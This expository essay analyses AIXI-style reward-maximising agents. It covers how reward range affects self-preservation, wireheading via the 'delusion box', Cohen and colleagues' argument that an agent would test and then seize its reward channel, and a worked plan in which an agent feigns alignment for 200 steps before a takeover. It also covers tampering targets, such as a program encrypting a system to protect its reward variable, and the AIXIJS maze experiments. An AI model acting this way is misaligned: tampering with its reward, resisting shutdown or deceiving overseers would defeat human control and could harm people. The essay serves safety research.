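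Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative, an agent that already knows its environment avoids any action certain to kill it, provided that some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, they prove that such an agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available. The range of rewards therefore controls how much the agent tries to preserve itself. They tentatively suggest using this as a safety device, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so. They acknowledge that such an agent would be dangerous in its own way and would need a relatively safe method of self-destruction.

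AIXI's own survival biases what it learns about how dangerous its environment is. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely: that it is safe, and that it has a 10% chance of dying at every step. If it survives 20 steps, the probability it assigns to the dangerous hypothesis falls to about 11%, because its chance of surviving that long under that hypothesis is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. AIXI now puts its risk of dying at the next step at about 1%, even if the true figure is 10%. It can never observe its own death, the one event that would correct this belief. Martin and colleagues prove that in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying from the actions it actually takes falls towards zero.

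This does not make AIXI reckless about everything. If it has never jumped off a cliff, it has no experience of surviving the jump, so it may go on believing that jumping is fatal. Martin and colleagues conclude that AIXI learns that it will survive the actions it actually takes, but not necessarily that it would survive any action it could take.

### Missing probability as ignorance

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* finds no strong argument that missing probability and death tend to coincide. A hypothesis might stop producing percepts because it predicts poorly, not because the world is about to end. On this view, the missing probability represents complete ignorance about what comes next, and a cautious agent might plan for the worst continuation.

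If rewards are never negative and 0 is among the possible rewards, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. This has the same value as death, so both interpretations lead to the same choices. With other reward ranges, they can lead to different choices. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but each time there is a one in two chance that the percepts end before the reward arrives. The first step counts for one half, the next for a quarter, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1. If the missing percepts mean death, always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If they mean ignorance, the worst continuation is a reward of 1 at every step, because 1 is the lowest possible reward. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so the agent takes it.

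With rewards between −1 and 0, the difference is even greater, because negative rewards make an agent seek its own death only if it interprets missing probability as death. Such an agent gives the missing probability a value of 0, the best possible outcome. An agent that plans for the worst treats it as a reward of −1 forever and avoids it.

### The choice of reward range

Hutter sets the minimum reward at 0 partly for convenience, since his computable variant AIXI*tl* needs it. Alexander and Hutter study rewards from −1 to 1, a range that is symmetric between reward and punishment. For each agent they define a *dual*, which acts as the original would if every reward in its history had the opposite sign. Each environment also has a dual, which swaps rewards and punishments. If an agent earns a total of 0.7 in some environment, its dual earns −0.7 in the dual environment.

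Alexander and Hutter then choose a universal machine on which each environment and its dual have equally short programs. Any universal machine can be converted into one like this by starting every program with a keyword that indicates whether to use its rewards as written or reverse them. They credit a similar trick to earlier work by Shane Legg and Joel Veness. With such a machine, an agent and its dual have Legg-Hutter scores of equal size and opposite sign. An agent that ignores its rewards is its own dual, so its score is 0.

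This partly fixes the problem that an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum on some universal machines. On a symmetric machine, such an agent's losses in the dual environment cancel its lucky gains in the original. But the symmetry doesn't rule out a machine that favours some other poor policy, as long as that policy responds to rewards. Allowing negative rewards also means that an environment can alternate between 1 and −1 forever, so its rewards have no definite total. Alexander and Hutter exclude such environments.

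Their measure gives some agents a negative score, but these agents are not necessarily incompetent, since getting every question wrong on a true-or-false test is as hard as getting every one right. Someone who knew that an agent's score was negative could reverse its rewards and benefit from its abilities. Alexander and Hutter suggest that the absolute value of the score is an equally valid measure, which shows how well an agent can push its rewards to either extreme.

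Catt proves that an environment in which past rewards don't influence what happens next can be replaced by one whose only rewards are 0 and 1, without changing the value of any policy that ignores past rewards. A reward of 0.7, for example, becomes a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, which keeps the average the same. The result covers the standard models of reinforcement learning.

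In AIXI's more general setting, an exact match is not always possible, because a reward can also carry information about later rewards. Suppose the first reward is 0, ½ or 1. After a 0, every later reward is 1. After a ½, later rewards average two thirds, and after a 1, they average one third. If the first reward is recorded only as a zero or a one, two of these three cases must share the same record, although their futures have different values. The agent can still tell them apart if the environment repeats the original reward in its observations. Catt also notes that the designer can shift any range of rewards to run from 0 to 1 without affecting the best policy, but if the agent can die, the designer must then assign a reward to death.

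## How AIXI can still take control of its reward

Hutter warned early on, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, that a sufficiently intelligent robot might raise its reward by psychologically manipulating or threatening the human teachers who supply it. He didn't regard this as a flaw specific to AIXI, since anything more intelligent than people could manipulate them. Where no people are involved and the reward serves the robot's survival, he thought AIXI might hack directly into its reward feedback. But he expected it to resist, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long run. He compared this to the way most people avoid hard drugs.

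This reassurance holds only if the hack shortens the agent's life. AIXI's equation adds up rewards, so survival matters only because a dead agent receives none. If AIXI has 100 steps left and receives 0.5 at each, it expects a total of 50. A hack that gives 1 per step but destroys the robot after 30 steps yields 30, so AIXI refuses it. If the robot would last 60 steps, the hack yields 60 and AIXI accepts it. An agent that could hack its reward and also keep itself working would have no reason to refuse the hack. Hutter raised the question of manipulated teachers again in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), and suggested that the theory of AIXI could eventually settle how such agents would treat others.

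*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) distinguishes an agent that falsifies its own inputs from one that corrupts the source of its rewards. When people give the rewards, the designers intend the agent to change the world in ways people value. But people are part of the agent's environment, so it may be able to change them instead. Researchers call both problems *wireheading*, after a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner ran wires into the reward centres of rats' brains. The rats could press a lever to send a current through the wires, and preferred this to eating.

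*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking. The boat that circled a lagoon for points exploited a badly chosen score that was still computed as designed, while a wireheading agent interferes with the measurement. A better scoring rule would fix the boat race but would not stop an agent that can rewrite its score. AIXI's equation does not distinguish the two cases, because it represents reward only as the number the agent receives.

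### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) gives the agent a very easy way to wirehead. The *delusion box* is a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its percepts before they arrive. The environment then has two parts, the box and an *inner environment*, which is the world in the ordinary sense. Each action also has two parts:

$$a_t=(d_t,\ a^e_t)\qquad\qquad o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$$

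The inner environment receives the ordinary action $a^e_t$ and produces a percept $o^e_t$, which includes a reward. The box runs the program $d_t$ on this percept and sends the result, $o_t$, to the agent. At first, the program leaves every percept unchanged. The inner environment cannot read the program.

In the chess example, the inner environment might send the opponent's reply and a reward of 0. The agent could program the box to pass on the reply but turn the 0 into a 1. From then on, the agent would see the real game and receive the maximum reward whether it won or lost.

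This setup fits all of AIXI's assumptions about the boundary. The box and the inner environment together take in actions and return percepts, so they form an ordinary environment that AIXI can learn about. Nothing in it can read or change the agent. The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to think the box probably exists.

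### When a reward-seeking agent uses the box

Let *P* be the probability the agent gives to the box being there, and $\bar r$ the reward per step it expects if the box is there but it doesn't use it. Ring and Orseau make the same worst-case comparison as for the Simpleton Gambit, with a missing box in place of a false offer. They get the same bound, so the agent uses the box no later than when

$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

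The threshold is 0.50 for an agent that expects no reward without the box, 0.67 for one that expects 0.5 per step, and 0.91 for one that expects 0.9. These are upper limits, and an agent may try the box at a much lower *P*. For example, an agent with 100 steps left might earn 0.5 per step whether or not there is a box, and lose only one step's reward if it tries to use a box that isn't there. Trying is then worth 100*P* + 49.5(1 − *P*) and carrying on is worth 50, so the agent tries as soon as *P* exceeds about 1%.

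### Agents with other goals

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan in the same way but value different things:

| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it receives | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a set goal, the sooner the better | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next percept correctly | Yes |
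| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently |

The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal only once, and each step of delay halves the value of doing so. Its goal is defined by what it observes, so a false observation counts as much as a true one. If the box could produce the required observations in *n* steps and reaching the goal without it would take *l* steps, the agent will use the box once *P* exceeds 2 to the power of *n* − *l*, if not before. If *n* is 3 and *l* is 10, any *P* above 1/128 is enough.

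The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to make its percepts easy to predict. While learning a complicated world, it makes many wrong predictions, roughly one for each bit in the world's description. It makes fewer while learning that *some* box exists, because all the environments with a box together have more weight than the one true environment. So the agent can become convinced that a box exists long before it understands the rest of the world. It then programs the box to send a simple sequence and no longer has to predict the world.

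The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, has a reason not to use the box all the time. The box's output is the agent's own work and tells it nothing new about the inner environment, so constant use would stop it from learning. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows which environment it is in, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for a general AI. However, wanting knowledge gives the agent no reason to do what people want.

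Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent to a drug user, except that it doesn't lose its ability to reason. It needs to falsify only its reward and can leave its observations intact. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must replace what they see, which blinds them to the world. They also note that a Gödel machine would use the delusion box. Its proofs protect its program from harmful rewrites, but using the box doesn't require a rewrite.

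### An agent that only tries to survive

In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau leave AIXI's model and let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. They introduce a *survival agent*, which has a utility of 1 at every step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. Under some conditions, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like it:

- The environment can replace the agent's code with only one other program, a simpleton that always takes the same action and makes the box send a reward of 0.
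- The box can change the reward without hiding any information about the inner environment, including the true reward.
- The agent already knows its environment, so it has nothing left to learn.

As long as its code is intact, the reward-seeking agent sets the box to 1 and receives a reward of 1. Once the environment has installed the simpleton, the reward is 0. The agent therefore receives 1 at exactly those steps where its code is the original, so its reward matches the survival agent's utility function. Since both agents also look equally far ahead, the same policy is best for both.

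Ring and Orseau believe that this special case has more general implications, and that learning agents would end up behaving the same way. They present their results as statements with supporting arguments, not as theorems. The first condition is particularly important because if the environment could also install a program that kept the box at 1 and did nothing else, the reward-seeking agent would lose no reward by accepting it, while the survival agent would resist.

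The other agents resemble the survival agent less closely. The goal-seeking agent may need to see the real world to survive, but it can't while the box feeds it false observations. It might first seek safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. The prediction-seeking agent has a similar dilemma, since learning about dangers means making wrong predictions. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because a simpleton cannot learn, but staying intact doesn't satisfy it.

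AIXI cannot represent the loss of its own code, so it would not protect the code to prevent that loss. But it can represent the loss of a device that gives it a reward of 1 at every step. If somebody might unplug the device, AIXI has a reason to stop them.

### Two explanations of the same rewards

The delusion box makes wireheading easy, and Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has learned about it. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) examine how an agent would come to believe that its reward depends on the signal rather than on what the signal stands for.

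In their main example, a magic box has a screen that shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The number is always right, so the designers have no trouble deciding what to reward. A camera films the screen, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward.

At least two models explain the agent's rewards. In the *distal* model, the reward is the number on the screen, which depends on the state of the world. In the *proximal* model, the reward is the number that the camera sees. The names refer to how far each number is from the agent's calculations. Other candidates for the reward include the number that travels down the wire behind the camera.

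The agent's history cannot show which model is right. As long as nothing comes between the screen and the camera, the two numbers are the same, and both models fit every past reward. They disagree only about situations that have not happened yet. The agent can create one by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera:

| Situation | Screen | Camera | Reward in the distal model | Reward in the proximal model |
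|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step so far | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paper with a 1 in front of the camera | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

The agent receives a 1, which refutes the distal model. This result was inevitable because the number reaches the agent through the camera. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the idea that sending the reward itself satisfied the designers. A more accurate number would not help, since the number in this example is already perfectly accurate.

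Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, apply a shorter version of the argument to AIXI. Suppose a person rewards AIXI by pressing keys on a computer. One of AIXI's hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key the person presses. Because this hypothesis is true, they expect AIXI to come to believe it, and then to take control of the keys if any policy would let it. But a true hypothesis gains no weight over a rival that has predicted the same percepts, so the argument also needs the test with the paper.

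### Why the agent would run the test

The test pays because what the agent learns from it is useful for the rest of its life. Suppose the agent has *T* steps left and earns 0.6 per step by improving the world. If the proximal model is right, it could earn 1 per step by controlling what the camera sees. It gives this model a probability of *p*, and the test costs it one whole step's reward. Without the test, it earns 0.6*T*. With the test, it expects

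$$(T-1)(0.6+0.4\,p),$$

which is more than 0.6*T* when *p* is greater than 1.5/(*T* − 1).

For AIXI, *p* depends on the lengths of the programs. If these two models are the only ones left and the proximal model takes *n* more bits to describe, then *p* is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). A longer life makes the test worthwhile even for a less probable model:

| Steps left | Probability needed | Most extra bits at which AIXI still runs the test |
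|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.5% | 0 |
| 100 | 1.5% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.15% | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015% | 19 |

The agent may also lose less than this by running the test. If it writes a 1 on the paper, it gets 1 if the proximal model is right and still gets 0.6 if the model is wrong, so it loses only the effort of holding up the paper.

### From a piece of paper to lasting control

Holding up a piece of paper is a poor long-term plan, because someone would soon take it away or switch the agent off. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says the best plan under the proximal model is to make sure nobody can ever interfere with the camera.

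The interviewers asked why the agent wouldn't change the memory cell that holds its reward, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that it would have to protect the cell, since people who noticed the change would shut the machine down. AIXI models the cell, the camera and the people as parts of the environment, so it uses the same calculation for all of them.

The agent also always has a reason to take more precautions. If the chance of keeping the maximum reward is already 99.9999%, further precautions might raise it to 99.99999%, which slightly increases the expected sum of rewards. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a summary for general readers, mentions asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans as threats the agent would guard against. Every precaution takes energy that people also need, for example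 to grow food. Cohen and colleagues therefore expect a sufficiently advanced agent to leave people with too little energy to survive.

The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in the interview. AIXI satisfies the first two almost by definition, but the others depend on its prior and its situation:

| Assumption | Does it hold for AIXI? |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from | Yes, since it considers every computable environment |
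| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Yes, judged by its own prior |
| 3. It does not start out considering the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one | Depends on the universal machine and the task |
| 4. Testing the difference costs little | Depends on its actions and on how far ahead it looks |
| 5. With a rich enough set of actions, it is probably possible to take lasting control of the reward | Depends on its actions and its environment |
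| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in a game that it is possible to win | Plausible, but no theorem guarantees it |

The first four assumptions lead to the test, and the last two lead from the test to a takeover. An agent that satisfies only the first four would still value the signal over the state of the world but might never get a chance to act on that preference.

### When the distal model is simpler

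Assumption 3 can fail, and Cohen says it would fail for an agent that only ever plays chess. A world that consists of a chessboard and a rule that rewards checkmate takes few bits to describe. The proximal model must also include a planet with a computer on it, a simulated chess game, and a reward that depends on the computer's output. This could easily take thousands of extra bits. In the calculation above, even a million steps offset only 19 bits, so AIXI would go on playing chess and never look for another source of reward.

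Cohen replies that most economically useful work takes place in the real world, and that an agent doing such work needs a detailed model of its surroundings, including cameras and computers, whatever it believes about its reward. Identifying the reward with what the camera sees then adds little to the model. This applies to AIXI whenever its observations come from the same camera, because any program that predicts them must already compute what the camera will see.

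One of the interviewers suggested training the agent not to value the paper. People could cover the camera a few times and press a button to signal that these rewards don't count. But the button's signal also travels through some physical channel, so the proximal model can include it by treating the reward as what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. This makes the model longer, but it still fits the history. Cohen thinks it might be possible to make the proximal model so complicated that the agent ignores it, and would like others to look into this. The calculation somewhat supports this idea, since an extra 30 bits would outweigh even a billion steps. The difficulty is adding bits to every version of the proximal model without also adding them to the distal one.

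### When taking control costs too much

An agent may also have no way to run the test without losing much reward. A chess program can send only moves, and it is hard to see how it could use pawn moves to get someone to interfere with its reward. Cohen accepts this for chess but expects an agent with many more possible actions to find an experiment that loses little reward. A short horizon also makes the test less worthwhile, because one lost step is then a larger share of the reward the agent cares about. In the example above, an agent with two steps left would not run the test even if it were certain of the proximal model. Cohen regards short horizons as a possible safeguard but warns that an agent limited to one hour might break the clock that ends the hour.

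The takeover itself is much harder than the test. If an attempt is likely to fail, AIXI will not make it yet. Suppose AIXI has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.6 per step by doing its work. A successful takeover would give it 1 at every later step, and a failed one 0, because people would shut it down. If it has a 30% chance of success now and would have a 90% chance after 200 steps, its options are worth:

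| Plan | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Attempt the takeover now | 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 |
| Never attempt it | 0.6 × 1,000 = 600 |
| Work for 200 steps, then attempt it | 0.6 × 200 + 0.9 × 800 = 840 |

AIXI chooses the third plan, and for 200 steps nobody could tell it apart from an agent that shared its designers' goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues more generally that the mere possibility of tampering later gives an agent a reason to preserve itself and to deceive people, and that the agent may pursue its reward in the intended way only to avoid suspicion.

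Cohen doubts that other AI systems could guard the agent if they are also reward-seeking agents. A more advanced agent could offer to secure the maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. If two agents were equally powerful, he expects them to cooperate, since the same defence against comets would protect both rewards. He also thinks that giving the guard the goal of keeping the other agent's reward low would be unstable, because either side might gain a decisive advantage.

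### Whether agents have to aim at reward

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) rejects the idea that a system trained with rewards will generally try to get them. Turner's argument mainly concerns *policy gradient* methods, which use reward during training to make a neural network more likely to repeat actions that led to high reward. The network need not represent the reward, let alone pursue it.

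Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The training strengthens whatever calculations led the robot to do this, and these are probably about rubbish. Later the robot learns that the button controls its training and considers pressing it. It foresees that this would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish lying around. That would be a bad result according to its present goal, so it leaves the button alone. The realistic agent described earlier refuses to change its utility function for the same reason.

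Turner responds to the objection that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. He argues that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward in training, such as clearing up rubbish. He also points out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't make that their goal.

Cohen considers evolution a weak comparison because it is slow and adapts organisms only to what actually happens. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. A learning algorithm with a model of the world can test a policy in imagined situations and correct it before those situations arise. Cohen also describes an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out in the first few rounds what each game rewards, which it can do only by treating some of its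 observations as evidence of success. It could then interfere with those observations. In his view, an agent can't become far better than people at getting reward in new situations without trying to get it.

The two positions are closer than they seem. Cohen says that describing a chess program as believing that reward comes from winning means the same thing as saying that it just wants to win. In his terms, Turner's robot has a strong bias towards the distal model, so assumption 3 fails. The two sides disagree about how often training produces such a bias and whether it survives as systems become more capable.

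Recent experiments have not settled this. According to *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), language models trained in environments they could game sometimes go on to tamper with their own reward. Turner argues in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that cases of models gaming their specifications don't refute his claim, which was about what trained systems value. A model can exploit a flawed test without caring about the score it produces.

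These arguments don't apply to AIXI, which Turner himself calls "explicitly a reward-maximizer". He says that it would kill people and then wirehead forever, unless its reward were constant. He considers this irrelevant in practice because he doesn't expect real systems to become more like AIXI as they improve. AIXI has no goal shaped by training that it might want to protect. The robot considers how pressing the button would affect the rubbish, whereas AIXI compares plans only by the rewards in the square brackets of its equation. AIXI also doesn't have to press the button by accident and develop a habit, because it can predict from other evidence that pressing it would bring reward.

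Turner's "always" is still too strong. AIXI leaves its reward alone if its prior makes the proximal model too improbable to test, if its horizon is too short, or if it has no action that would give it control. In each case the agent's beliefs or circumstances protect the reward, and these may change when it gets a new body, a longer life or a wider range of actions.

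## Agents that can reach some of their own parts

AIXI treats the camera, the wire and the memory cell that holds its reward as one undivided environment. This is enough to predict what AIXI would do, but it doesn't tell a designer which parts of a machine need protection. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) start from AIXI, which they call fully dualistic, and let its actions reach its own parts, one part at a time. They call an agent that can reach some of its own parts *partially embedded*. A theory of fully embedded agents had been hard to find, and they hoped this intermediate case would be easier to reason about.

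### Drawing an agent as a causal graph

A *causal graph* shows each part of a system as a node, with an arrow from one node to another if the first can directly affect the second. In the chess example, the program's move affects the state of the board, and that state determines the text and reward the program receives. The arrow from the action to the state represents the influence the designers want. Majha and colleagues add arrows from the action to other nodes and ask which of these arrows the agent could use to get more reward.

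Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove in *Agent Incentives* that an agent can have an incentive to control a part only if a path of arrows in a causal diagram runs from its decision, through that part, to its utility. In one example, a program recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the reader's opinions and the opinions affect the clicks, so the program may have an incentive to change people's opinions.

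Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a graph can rule out an incentive, but a path in it can't establish one, because an arrow means only that one part *can* affect another. For example, an agent gains nothing by changing a reward function that already gives the maximum everywhere.

### The six targets

Majha and colleagues number six parts that an agent might change:

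| Target | What the change does | When it can raise the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward signal | Replaces the number the agent receives | Whenever the number is below the maximum |
| 2. Reward function | Changes the rule that produces the number | Whenever the agent maximises the reward it receives |
| 3. Observation signal | Replaces what the sensors report | Only if the reward depends on observations |
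| 4. Observation function | Changes how the sensors turn the world into observations | Only if the reward depends on observations |
| 5. Belief | Overwrites what the agent takes to be true | Only if the reward depends on beliefs |
| 6. Belief update | Changes how observations become beliefs | Only if the reward depends on beliefs |

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) illustrates the first target with an imaginary program that looks after a computer system. While inspecting a suspicious process, the program notices that a variable in memory matches its own reward almost perfectly. It finds that it can raise its reward far above the normal range by changing this variable. It then starts encrypting the system with its own secret key so that nothing can lower the variable again.

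A change to the second target, the reward function, can have a lasting effect, because the function produces all later rewards too. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show this in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

$$R=\theta_d\times(\text{diamonds in the goal area})+\theta_r\times(\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

Each θ is either 1 or −1, and the agent can switch it by stepping on a particular tile. The designers want diamonds, so the correct values are 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Suppose the agent can move one diamond and two rocks. With the correct values, the most reward it can get is 1 per step, by bringing in only the diamond. If it sets both values to 1, it can bring in everything and get 3 per step.

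Unlike the hedonistic agent, which replaced its utility function, the agent on the grid still tries to maximise the sum of received rewards. Only the rule that produces those rewards has changed. Everitt and Hutter note that an agent with this goal would protect the goal but not its reward function, even if it foresaw changes to itself.

The third and fourth targets matter when the machine computes its reward from observations. Majha and colleagues first draw a graph in which the reward depends directly on the state of the world, so the agent gets no extra reward by falsifying what it sees. But a real cleaning robot has no direct access to the state of a room, so its reward has to depend on some observation of it. Once the graph includes an arrow from observations to reward, the robot gains if its sensors show a clean room, even when the room is dirty. It could feed a recording into the camera's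 cable, which changes the observation signal, or rewrite the image software so that every room looks clean, which changes the observation function.

The robot also needs its camera to find its way around, so false observations would make it harder to navigate. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that this gives an agent some reason to leave its observations alone. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent no longer has this reason, since it can falsify that camera's picture and still see the room through its own. Adding a second camera could therefore make tampering more attractive.

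An agent whose reward depends directly on the state still uses its observations to choose its later actions, so it gains by wiping a dirty lens. Majha and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that such an agent has no incentive to influence its observations. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues allow for this incentive in their analysis. If an observation can affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the observation is to make it more informative.

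The last two targets arise when designers compute the reward from the agent's beliefs, which Hibbard proposed as a remedy for wireheading. A robot that loses reward for seeing dirt can avoid the loss by closing its eyes. If it loses reward for believing that the room is dirty, closing its eyes does not help, because doing so gives it no evidence that the dirt is gone. But the belief may be stored in memory the robot can reach. Majha and colleagues describe a robot that updates its beliefs perfectly and then overwrites the result with whichever belief yields the most reward.

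How long a false belief lasts depends on the edit. Suppose the robot sets its belief that the room is clean to 99%, and its camera then takes pictures that show dirt, each eight times as likely in a dirty room as in a clean one. If each picture counts as independent evidence, Bayesian updating lowers the belief to about 93% after one picture, 61% after two and 16% after three. The robot could preserve the false belief by setting it to 100%, which no later evidence can change, or by replacing the update routine with one that always returns the same belief.

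Either change also affects how the robot behaves. A robot that is certain the room is clean has no reason to clean it, so editing its belief also changes its later policy. Interference with beliefs is therefore a form of self-modification, which AIXI's equation cannot represent.

### A maze with a built-in shortcut

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents a browser program in which approximations of AIXI move around a maze of square tiles. In the standard version, each step carries a penalty of 1, and the agent has to find the one tile with a dispenser, which gives a reward of 100 three times out of four. To demonstrate wireheading, Aslanides added a blue tile that alters the agent's sensors so that every later reward is about 10^16, the largest whole number JavaScript can handle safely.

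The agent in this demonstration looks six steps ahead. It searches for the dispenser as usual until the blue tile comes within that range, then goes straight to the tile. Afterwards it does nothing useful, because every action brings the same enormous reward.

Majha and colleagues extended the program to cover the first four targets, on grids from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20. In the original version, the blue tile replaces the reward signal. In their new versions, it changes the reward function so that every tile gives the maximum reward, replaces the agent's observations so that the agent seems to be surrounded by dispensers, or changes the observation function so that every tile seems to contain a dispenser. The agent used the blue tile in every run they show. Agents with limited computing power sometimes failed to use the tile, but Majha and colleagues report that agents used it consistently once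 the planner looked far enough ahead. They did not test changes to beliefs or to the belief update.

These experiments confirm that a planner told to maximise received reward will use a shortcut that is already in its model, but they don't test whether it would discover one. The agent knows the whole layout from the start, except for the dispenser's location. It heads for the blue tile before it has ever stepped on it, so its model must already include what the tile does. Majha and colleagues give no success rates, so it is unclear how often an agent with a given horizon found the opportunity.

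The size of the replacement reward makes the result almost inevitable. The dispenser can give at most 600 in six steps. Even if the agent thought the tile had only one chance in ten trillion of working, a single reward of 10^16 would have an expected value of 1,000.

AIXI's own model limits rewards to a fixed range, which makes the choice much closer. Suppose the blue tile gave 100 at every step, the most the dispenser ever gives. Ignoring discounting, an agent that is already at the dispenser and looks six steps ahead has these options:

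| Plan | Expected reward over six steps |
|---|---|
| Stay at the dispenser | 6 × 75 = 450 |
| Go to a blue tile one step away | 5 × 100 − 1 = 499 |
| Go to a blue tile two steps away | 4 × 100 − 2 = 398 |

The agent would leave for a neighbouring tile but not for a tile two steps away. The longer trip would be worthwhile only if the agent looked at least nine steps ahead. A longer horizon still favours the shortcut, but much less strongly than in the experiments.

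### Whether the reward is part of the environment

Majha and colleagues call an agent *dualistic* if its actions have arrows only to the environment's state node, and *partially embedded* otherwise. They give AIXI as an example of a dualistic agent and write that it cannot influence its observation, reward or belief nodes. But they also write in the same paper that a sufficiently intelligent approximation of AIXI would modify its reward signal.

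Part of the conflict comes from wording. Even a dualistic chess program influences its reward, because its moves change the board and the board determines the reward. "Cannot influence" must therefore mean that AIXI cannot influence the reward *directly*. But this doesn't explain how an approximation of AIXI could tamper with the reward signal.

The answer depends on what counts as the state. For the claim about tampering, Majha and colleagues cite *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016). In that paper's model, the state includes a function, much like the corruption function described earlier, that turns the correct reward into the one the agent receives. An agent that acts only on the state can therefore still falsify its reward.

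The same machine can therefore be dualistic in one diagram and partially embedded in another, even though it takes the same actions and gets the same rewards in both. Suppose a chess program can overwrite the memory cell that holds its reward. If the state includes the cell, the program's actions need only an arrow to the state, so the program is dualistic. If the state is just the chessboard and the cell has its own node, the actions also need an arrow to the cell, so the program is partially embedded.

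Majha and colleagues define the state as everything that the other nodes leave out, so it shrinks whenever somebody draws another node. Hutter once proposed a more objective boundary, in which the state gives the position of every atom in the universe. But the state would then include the atoms of the memory cell and of the computer that runs the agent, so any physical machine would count as dualistic, even one that could rewrite its own program.

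In AIXI's equation, the whole reward channel is part of the environment, so AIXI can wirehead even though it is dualistic. The first four targets therefore give AIXI no new power. Separate nodes help designers describe which part of a machine has changed, but AIXI can represent all four changes as effects on its percepts. The maze works the same way, since the original blue tile replaces the environment's routine for generating percepts and leaves the agent's program alone. Only changes to beliefs and to the belief update cross the boundary between agent and environment in AIXI's equation.

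### What an agent can do and what it would choose

Majha and colleagues also define which agents are vulnerable to wireheading. They compare the set of policies for a dualistic agent with the set for a partially embedded agent. The partially embedded agent is *wirehead-vulnerable* if the two sets differ in every environment of a certain kind, and *strongly* wirehead-vulnerable if they have no policy in common. Their abstract describes vulnerable agents as those that "choose to behave differently" from dualistic ones, but the formal definitions do not involve choice.

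A one-step example shows why this matters. A chess machine can play properly, for an average reward of 0.5, or edit its reward cell, for a reward of 1. One version of the machine has access to the cell and the other does not:

| | Policies it could follow | Best policy if it wants reward | Best policy if it wants to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without access | Play | Play | Play |
| With access | Play or edit | Edit | Play |

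If the sets contain every policy the machine *could* follow, they differ in the first column regardless of the machine's goal. A machine whose only goal is to win would then count as vulnerable, although it would never edit the cell. Both sets also contain the policy of playing, so even a machine that always edits the cell would not be strongly vulnerable.

The definitions work better if the sets contain only the best policies. The reward-seeking machine is then strongly vulnerable in this example, because its best policy changes completely when it gains access. The machine whose goal is to win is not vulnerable at all. But this reading requires knowing the agent's goal, which the definitions leave out.

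*Agent Incentives* builds the goal into its definition. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a part *X* if, under every optimal policy π*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U].$$

Here *U* is the agent's utility, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility it would get if *X* alone responded as though the agent had made decision *d*, with everything else unchanged. The reward-seeking machine's best decision is to edit the cell, for a utility of 1. If the cell alone responded as though the machine had played chess, the utility would drop to 0.5, so the machine has an incentive to control the cell. A machine whose utility depends only on winning would lose nothing from the same change, so it has no such incentive.

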